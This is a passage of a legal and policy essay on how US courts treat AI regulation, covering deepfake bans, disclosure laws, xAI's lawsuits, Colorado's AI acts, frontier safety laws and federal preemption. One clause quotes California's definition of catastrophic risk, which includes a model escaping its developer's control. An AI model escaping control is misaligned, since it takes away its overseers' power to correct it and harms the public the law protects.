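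By Barthold's reasoning, a law that makes an AI company cautious restricts its users too. An opponent might reply that readers are entitled only to whatever text is left after the government has regulated its source. Barthold answers with a 1959 case in which a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of stocking an obscene book, though the city did not have to prove he knew what was in it. The Court reversed the conviction because a bookseller in that position would stock only books he had checked, leaving the public with fewer to read.

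Barthold's other argument is about developers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, like a newspaper editor's. An AI company also makes choices when it selects training data, sets training goals and decides what the model should refuse.

The argument against protection is that AI output has no human speaker. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform would be expressing anything if it let an AI system decide which posts were hateful. Conway drew on that opinion. The law professor Peter Salib argues that developers build models that can say almost anything, so no particular answer is the developer's message. Barthold considers it unworkable to test whether a human chose each output.

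Comparing two outputs helps show what divides them. If a developer instructs its model not to recommend candidates, a refusal carries out a decision that people at the company made, but if the model invents a legal case, nobody at the company chose that sentence or would defend it. The editorial argument is strong for the refusal and weak for the invented case, whose protection therefore depends almost entirely on readers' rights. Those rights are well established, but the speech in Barthold's cases was all written by humans, and the Court never had to decide whether that mattered.

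Calling a chatbot a "product" does not settle the matter either. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the readers could not sue the publisher under product-liability law. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. People use chatbots in both ways, to argue about politics and to work out a dose of medicine. Courts may well protect most of what a chatbot says while allowing lawsuits over how a company designed it, which is roughly the line Conway drew.

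Judges had little occasion to answer her question in the AI cases described below. One concerned a man who used AI to make a parody, another concerned a company's statements about its own data, and another was a lawsuit that came too late.

### Bans on deepfakes and nudified images

A ban on deepfakes is content-based, so it normally has to pass strict scrutiny. In the summer of 2024, Christopher Kohls made an AI-generated parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video. Elon Musk reposted it, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". California enacted its election-deepfake laws that September. Kohls sued the same month, and Musk's company X and a satire site also challenged the laws.

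California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He relied on Section 230, the federal liability shield for online platforms, and did not rule on the First Amendment challenge. Congress could therefore let states pass such laws again by amending Section 230, an option it would not have if he had struck the law down on First Amendment grounds.

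The other law, AB 2839, let people sue those who posted the banned deepfakes and required labels on satire. Mendez struck it down later that month on First Amendment grounds. California had argued that such deepfakes are harmful lies that the amendment doesn't protect, but in 2012 the Supreme Court had struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and declined to treat falsehood alone as unprotected. When Mendez first blocked most of AB 2839 in 2024, he also noted that a label in the required type size would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

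California appealed. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, Liberty Legal Foundation (2026) objected to phrases such as "harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". The New York law on crime magazines had the same weakness because it too defined an offence partly by a publication's possible effect on its audience. In 2026 a court struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes, also under the First Amendment rather than Section 230.

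Minnesota's ban on "nudification" is still in force, mainly because xAI, Musk's AI company, was slow to challenge it. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and covers AI technology that adds realistic intimate parts to a picture of a person, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The judge refused because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed the same day.

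xAI's main argument is overbreadth, which means that a law covers so much lawful speech that a court should not enforce it at all. The state has a useful precedent. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against distributing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, because of the harm to the people in them. But that law punished distribution, and the new one applies to the tool that makes the image, whether or not anyone shares it. The ban probably has better prospects than the election laws, since it protects identifiable victims and has no obvious effect on political debate. The September order is no evidence either way.

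### Three tests for compelled disclosure

Most state laws on advanced AI make companies publish information instead of banning content. Forcing someone to speak also triggers the First Amendment, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might use:

- Strict scrutiny is the starting point, because a law that dictates what a company must say is content-based.
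- The *Central Hudson* test is the form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, the rule must directly advance it, and the rule must not be more extensive than necessary. The name comes from a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for governments to pass. It applies to required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and must not be unduly burdensome. In the original case, from 1985, the Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

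Until 2018 courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. That year the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state services. It said abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial too, and some judges have agreed even where the dispute is scientific. Courts have rejected required cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked food, because scientists disagree about the risk.

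The Ninth Circuit matters most here because many leading AI companies are headquartered in California. Its disclosure rulings since 2019 look inconsistent at first.

| What the law made companies disclose | Year | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | 2019 | *Zauderer* | Stood |
| Risks that online services pose to children, and plans to reduce them | 2024 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
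| How social media companies treat categories such as hate speech and misinformation | 2024 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Greenhouse gases from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | 2026 | Intermediate scrutiny | Stood |
| Greenhouse gases from suppliers, customers and other third parties | 2026 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Financial risks that climate change poses to the company | 2026 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

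All six were early rulings on whether the challengers were likely to win. The judges generally tolerated requirements that a company report facts about its own product or conduct, but resisted requirements that it give opinions.

The two 2024 cases show how judges decide what counts as an opinion. The online-services law covered speech that was lawful but potentially harmful to minors, and the court held that it "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State" (quoted by AEI). The social media law, at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), required companies to report how their policies dealt with categories the state had chosen, but did not require them to change those policies. The judges thought that a company could not report on its handling of hate speech without taking a position on what hate speech is. They suggested that a state could still require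 companies to publish their existing policies.

The climate ruling of 9 November 2026 is the closest precedent for AI safety laws because it concerned risk, not online content. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had challenged two 2023 California laws, which opponents said would impose massive costs (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The majority held that a company's figures for its own emissions are factual and relevant to investors, and that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". It also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

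The requirement to report climate-related financial risk failed because it would have made companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that the court also thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. So a law that limits dangerous conduct may be easier to defend in court than one that makes companies write about it, even though the limit would burden them much more.

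### xAI and the training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of the data used to train their generative AI models. The summaries must describe the data's sources and approximate size, and whether the data include copyrighted work, personal information or synthetic (computer-generated) data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement took effect.

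On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He started from strict scrutiny, then asked whether the summaries were commercial speech and concluded that they probably were, since they help people compare the models on sale. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that the state's real aim was to root out bias. Bernal answered that the passage came from a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the law required companies to discuss bias. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, also considers xAI's bias argument weak, along with its claim that the exemptions for security and defence make the law discriminatory.

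Bernal then declined to use the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used it only in cases about misleading advertising, though he was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial. Under *Central Hudson*, he thought it was too early to say whether California had required more than it needed to. He warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

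xAI appealed, and it wants strict scrutiny. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's answer that the summaries are "classic commercial speech". Free-speech advocates are not all on the company's side. The brief described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California, on the ground that accurate information about products serves the public's interest in open debate.

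A broad ruling for xAI on appeal would also threaten the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Supporters of AB 2013 quoted there think xAI will probably lose, but they worry that a narrower win for California, under *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, would give companies a stronger basis for suing over each new law. xAI's other two claims, that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and is too vague, put fewer statutes at risk.

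On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The climate ruling nine days before xAI's request probably helps California, because a summary of training data, much like a report of a company's own emissions, describes what the company did and requires no forecast. But the judges in the climate case did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, one of the three disagreed in part, and the full court could still rehear the case.

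### Age checks and chatbot rules

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trade association for the pornography industry argued for strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material and the check makes that harder. The Court had used strict scrutiny in 2004 when it kept a similar federal law on hold, partly because filtering software seemed a less restrictive way to protect children.

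Six justices upheld the Texas law under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, as the Court had held in *Ginsberg*, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. He therefore considered the burden on adults incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the law restricted adults because of what they wanted to see. She would have required Texas to show that it had no less burdensome method, though she thought the state might be able to do so.

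The decision made age checks for sexual material much easier to defend in court. It did not overrule *Brown*, so a state that restricts minors' access to violent or upsetting material still faces strict scrutiny. A law that makes chatbot companies check ages before allowing sexual role-play is close to the Texas law, although that law's one-third threshold makes little sense for a service that writes its content on request. A law that bars minors from chatbots that act as friends or companions is much closer to California's game law, and Barthold expects most such bans to fail.

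Defenders of rules on children's use of companion chatbots have an argument that California lacked in *Brown*. A game's script is the same for every buyer, but a companion chatbot responds to one child, remembers what the child said and can encourage the child to keep talking. To regulate those features, a state could limit session lengths or require breaks without mentioning any subject, and then ask courts to apply intermediate scrutiny. A federal judge in California applied that test to a state limit on notifications that online services send to minors, and still blocked the limit because it left out too many comparable services.

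California's chatbot law, SB 243, is more modest. Since January 2026, companion chatbots that could pass for human have had to identify themselves as AI, and operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* predicted that the notices would be challenged and that the *Zauderer* questions would decide the outcome. The notice that a user is talking to a machine should be easy to defend because it is true and undisputed. A required warning that chatbots damage children's mental health would be harder to defend because researchers dispute that claim.

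### Testing and approval before release

A law could also require developers to test a model before they release it, or to wait for an official's permission. If a model is a means of expression, a permit for it looks like a film board's certificate, and a court would at least demand safeguards like those in *Freedman*. The restriction might even be more severe than a film ban, because refusing a model would block everything it might ever produce rather than a single picture. Barthold's bookseller argument also applies, because users lose whatever the company cannot release.

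Supporters of approval compare it to the licensing of drugs and aircraft. They argue that an official who tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is measuring what the model can do, not judging the views it expresses. They add that many products contain text, such as a manual, and still have to undergo safety inspections.

Courts faced a version of this dispute over computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but federal export rules required him to get a licence first. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the code was expression and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint without adequate safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed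 that code is speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the code did when run.

Approval rules have their best chance of surviving in court under the DVD case, provided that their tests really are about function. A rule that blocks the release of models that can break into power stations fits that case well. If the regulator could also refuse a model for bias or misinformation, officials would be judging the content of its output, and the rule would resemble the ban on "sacrilegious" films. The amount of discretion officials have matters too. A duty to run certain tests and keep the results leaves the decision to publish with the company, so it is hardly a prior restraint. A duty to wait for permission with no deadline is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. No American court seems to have ruled on such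 a requirement for AI models.

### Wording a duty to publish a risk framework

Frontier safety laws commonly require a developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. How vulnerable that requirement is to a First Amendment challenge depends largely on its wording. The clauses below are invented examples, and the tests are inferred from Ninth Circuit rulings.

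| Draft clause | Likely test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "List the safety tests you ran on the model before release and their results." | Intermediate or *Zauderer* | Past facts about the company's own product |
| "Publish the procedure you use to decide whether to release a model." | Intermediate or *Zauderer* | An existing policy, in the company's own terms |
| "Estimate the chance that your model will contribute to a catastrophe, and explain why that chance is acceptable." | Strict | A forecast and a value judgment, like the climate-risk reports |
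| "Explain how your model prevents extremism and misinformation." | Strict | Contested categories that the state chose |
| "Report the risks created by other companies that build on your model." | Probably strict | Conduct of third parties, like suppliers' emissions |
| "Follow the procedure you have published." | Probably rational basis | Mainly a rule about conduct |

Rewriting can save much of the third clause. The state could require any developer that has estimated the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe to publish the estimate and the method. The developer would then report an assessment it had already made and would not have to form a view for the state. A developer could avoid this duty by making no estimate, so the legislature could separately require certain tests, which is a rule about conduct, and then require the developer to publish the results.

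California's SB 53 is mostly on the safer side of this line, since developers describe their own approach to risk. But it also requires them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A challenger would compare those summaries to the climate-risk reports and add that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. The state would answer that developers choose their own thresholds and methods under SB 53, whereas the climate law made companies use a framework the state had prescribed. The state's answer seems better to me from the text of the law, but a judge who regards the subject as contested might not accept it.

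Even a purely factual disclosure requirement faces strict scrutiny unless the speech it compels counts as commercial. Bernal accepted the training-data summaries because they help customers choose between models, and the climate judges accepted emissions figures because investors use them. Legislators usually defend frontier safety laws as protecting the general public, but most people will never buy access to the models. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise drafters to connect each disclosure to the product and its users. Safety-test results would clearly help a hospital or bank choose a model, and legislators could write that into the statute.

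The state would also need evidence that publication helps. California could cite measured cuts in emissions under mandatory reporting. But catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure yet whether published frameworks prevent them, so a state would have to rely on indirect signs, such as developers testing more thoroughly once outsiders can read the results.

One badly worded clause can endanger the rest of a law. The judges in the climate case sent it back for a ruling on whether the emissions law can survive without its section on third parties. If it cannot, the valid duties will probably be struck down too. Suppose a framework law contains four duties, each with an independent 85% chance of surviving a challenge. If one invalid duty voids the whole law, the law has a 52% chance of surviving (0.85⁴). If a court can remove only the invalid duties, an average of 3.4 of the four survive.

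## Repeal, delay and federal override of AI rules

Colorado replaced its first AI law before any court ruled on it. xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and five weeks later the governor signed a new one that dropped the part xAI objected to most. Politicians also revoked President Biden's AI order and delayed the European Union's deadlines for high-risk AI before any judge had considered them.

### Colorado's first AI law

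Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law. It applied to companies that built or used "high-risk" systems for decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and financial services. Their main duty was to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including cases where software unintentionally disadvantaged people because of race, sex or another protected trait.

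Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it. A letter to the Commerce Department from the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, quotes Polis's signing statement, which called the law a "complex regulatory regime". The letter adds that Polis has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including Colorado's.

Companies originally had to comply with Colorado's AI law from 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, so in a special session that August they delayed the date to 30 June 2026. With the outcome still uncertain the following spring, Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* advised employers to prepare as though the June date would hold, while watching for a reprieve.

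xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the company argued that the law would force developers to re-engineer their models' answers to fit views the state preferred, which is a First Amendment claim. It also relied on due process, on equal protection, and on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade between states even where Congress has passed no law.

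Two weeks later, the federal government joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups, which the department thought would push them to treat people differently by race and sex. It also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

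Weiser did not defend the law in court that spring. All three parties asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. The judge did not assess whether xAI was likely to win, although some accounts call the order an injunction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The bar also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act during that legislative session, so the parties evidently expected a replacement.

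Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, three days before the old act's second anniversary. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed. Legislators had been trying to revise the law since Polis signed it, and the new bill had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The June deadline alone might have been enough to get it passed, but two earlier attempts had failed when xAI and the Justice Department were not yet in court.

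### What Colorado kept

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "High-risk" AI systems used in consequential decisions | Software that uses personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own; older anti-discrimination laws apply |
| Internal controls | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for at least three years |
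| Developers tell their business customers | Uses, known risks and data | Uses, known limits, categories of training data and material updates |
| People affected get | Notice, reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

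Suppose a large employer in Denver uses software to rank job applicants and rejects a woman the software ranked low. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check the software for discrimination every year, whether or not anyone complained. The 2026 act requires it to give notice that software will influence the decision, and a prominent public posting is enough. After rejecting her, the employer must explain what part the software played and let her correct wrong data. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with power to reverse the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If she thinks the software was biased, she has to sue under the older laws.

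The new act also requires courts in such lawsuits to divide the fault between the software's developer and the company that used it, and it bars either from using a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. But it gives hospitals, insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices special treatment that the 2024 act lacked or had barely developed (Holland & Knight, 2026).

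Enforcement will be limited at first. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one employee's time. In October, Attorney General Weiser's department told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The statement won't bind the next attorney general, who takes over in January 2027 because Weiser has served the two terms the state allows. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules at the same stage.

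The duties start on 1 January 2027, but the court's pause applies to them too. If the attorney general adopts the final rules on that day, xAI has until 29 January to ask for its injunction. A judge who took three months to decide would rule at the end of April. The state could then act only on violations from mid-May. After the usual 60 days to fix violations, its first lawsuit would come in July 2027, more than three years after Polis signed the original act. The order sets no end date for the pause if xAI doesn't file.

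The replacement's repeal of the 2024 text also takes effect only in January 2027. On a literal reading, the old duties therefore came into force on 30 June 2026 and will apply for six months, though the attorney general cannot punish anyone who ignores them. By the measures used for films and comics, Colorado's first law lasted about two years on the books and was never enforced. It still had some effect, because companies paid lawyers to prepare for it.

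In July 2026, after Colorado had repealed its AI law, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that singled it out (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The statement warned companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to satisfy laws like Colorado's (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*).

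### The Biden order

President Biden's executive order on AI, of 30 October 2023, was easier to remove. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) counts more than 100 tasks that the order set for over 50 federal bodies, and it mostly relied on powers that agencies already had. The closest it came to a safety rule was requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports routine, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

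The order lasted just under fifteen months. Trump could end it without a vote in Congress or public comment, whereas the Federal Communications Commission had to build a case before abandoning the fairness doctrine. If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation, the new administration would have needed a formal process to withdraw it.

Some of the order's results outlasted it. Agencies had already written many of the reports and guidelines it asked for. The government's AI safety institute, set up after the order, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and several proposals in Congress would build on it.

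Executive rules can also come back quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Trump administration was in effect approving frontier models before release, and that a White House group called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop these measures as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

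### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with duties arriving in stages. The most demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

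The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines, as The National Law Review reported. The European Commission had argued that companies could not reasonably comply while the technical standards that spell out the duties were late.

Postponing a rule may weaken it even if its text stays the same. Businesses that have adapted to a rule have a reason to defend it, and none have yet adapted to a duty that has not started. In Colorado the first delay led to a repeal. Europe may differ, because the EU's Parliament and its member governments would both have to agree to a repeal, and because the amendment that postponed the Act's duties also made it stricter by banning AI apps that undress people in pictures and AI-generated sexual abuse material of children.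 The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban on the apps had begun to apply.

### The frontier safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic risks from AI, aimed at the few companies that build the most capable models. Colorado's acts instead regulate decisions about individuals. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

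All three were modeled on California's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The next year's state bills dropped the liability and focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025, and most of its duties took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide a model is dangerous, what safeguards they then add, how they protect the model from theft and who inside the company is responsible. They must review the framework every year.

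California's AI safety law requires developers to publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and limits before releasing it. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*). The law also protects employees who report dangers, as the Carnegie Endowment noted when Newsom signed it.

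The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's. It still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, $3 million. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

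Illinois followed in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that this is the right place to start while the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### From promise to legal duty

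AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to test models before release and share what they learned about risks. They intended these commitments to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit in February 2025. Some had not done so by then, and no government could enforce the commitment.

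Companies that did publish safety frameworks could also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell short, as *Time* reported. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer if others carried on. Film studios and comics publishers had the same problem with their codes.

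SB 53 supplies part of the missing enforcement. Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside security test before the release of any model that can find serious software flaws by itself, and the developer releases one without the test. In 2024 the company would have faced some bad publicity. Under SB 53, failing to follow its own framework is a violation even if the model does no harm, and so is making a materially false statement about following it. An employee who knows the test was skipped can report it with legal protection, which matters because outsiders would rarely find out.

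The company still writes its own promise, though, and chooses its own danger thresholds. It can lower its standards as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The California law did not prevent Anthropic's change, which came in the law's second month. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for the leading companies, which earn far more.

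So the laws are probably better at holding companies to their current safety commitments than at stopping them from weakening those commitments. They also require companies to publish commitments in the first place. Some companies may accept the laws readily because a developer that already publishes a framework has few new costs, and its rivals now have to publish one too.

### Attempts to override the states

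Congress can override all of these state laws, and since 2025 its members have repeatedly proposed doing so. The later proposals offer the states much better terms than the earlier ones did.

| Proposal | What the states would lose | Federal rules offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that courts strike down; possibly some federal money | None, though it asked for a bill |
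| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI model development, for three years | Published safety frameworks for the largest developers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models |
| Three bills, December 2026 | Nothing, where the state law is stronger | A regulator, model evaluations and power to block dangerous models |

The House put a moratorium on state AI rules into a budget bill in May 2025. The moratorium would have left most AI without specific federal or state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

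President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Because a president cannot preempt state law by executive order without authority from Congress, his order of 11 December 2025 worked indirectly. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states. The Colorado case was the department's first move against a state AI law under the order. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June that effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had opposed a parallel attempt by the Federal Communications Commission.

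The administration's attitude to AI risk changed during 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained that the override covered only state laws that specifically regulate model development, which would have included the frontier safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

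OpenAI published its own plan two days before Roll Call's report. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarised it, the plan proposed what OpenAI called reverse federalism, in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. Industry, civil-society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the Obernolte–Trahan draft (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the draft's frontier-safety core as the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, a narrower override.

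The override kept returning. A Senate draft reported in September would have let Washington block unsafe models but also displaced state AI laws, as described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, the main proposals went the other way. None of the three that Hashim and colleagues compared in December preempts stronger state laws, and they called this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable:

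- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify the companies' work and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

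The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Colorado and the EU both reconsidered their rules before a deadline, so a long lead-in gives opponents time to seek changes as well as giving companies time to prepare. Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

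### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of a federal override usually start with the cost of complying with many laws at once. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This is a fair complaint about laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary employers and landlords. The complaint is weaker against the frontier safety laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue and because the three states largely copied one another. A developer that can file an incident report in 72 hours for New York can also meet California's fifteen-day deadline.

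A better argument for federal override is that a state's rules can affect people who have no vote there. Developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a strict rule in California can determine what people in Texas can use. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office lacks, which should make it the better judge of some tests.

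Opponents of override mostly accept that a federal law would be useful. They object to a ceiling, a federal standard that forbids states to go further, rather than a floor, which states may build on. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping override made it worse than nothing. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act chose a floor. Maloy wanted Utah and other states to have room for their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

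A federal floor does not give companies the uniform rules they want, since any state can still set stricter ones. It also lets states try rules that turn out badly, as Colorado arguably did in 2024. But Colorado's legislators could fix their mistake within two years, and the other 49 states were not bound by it in the meantime.

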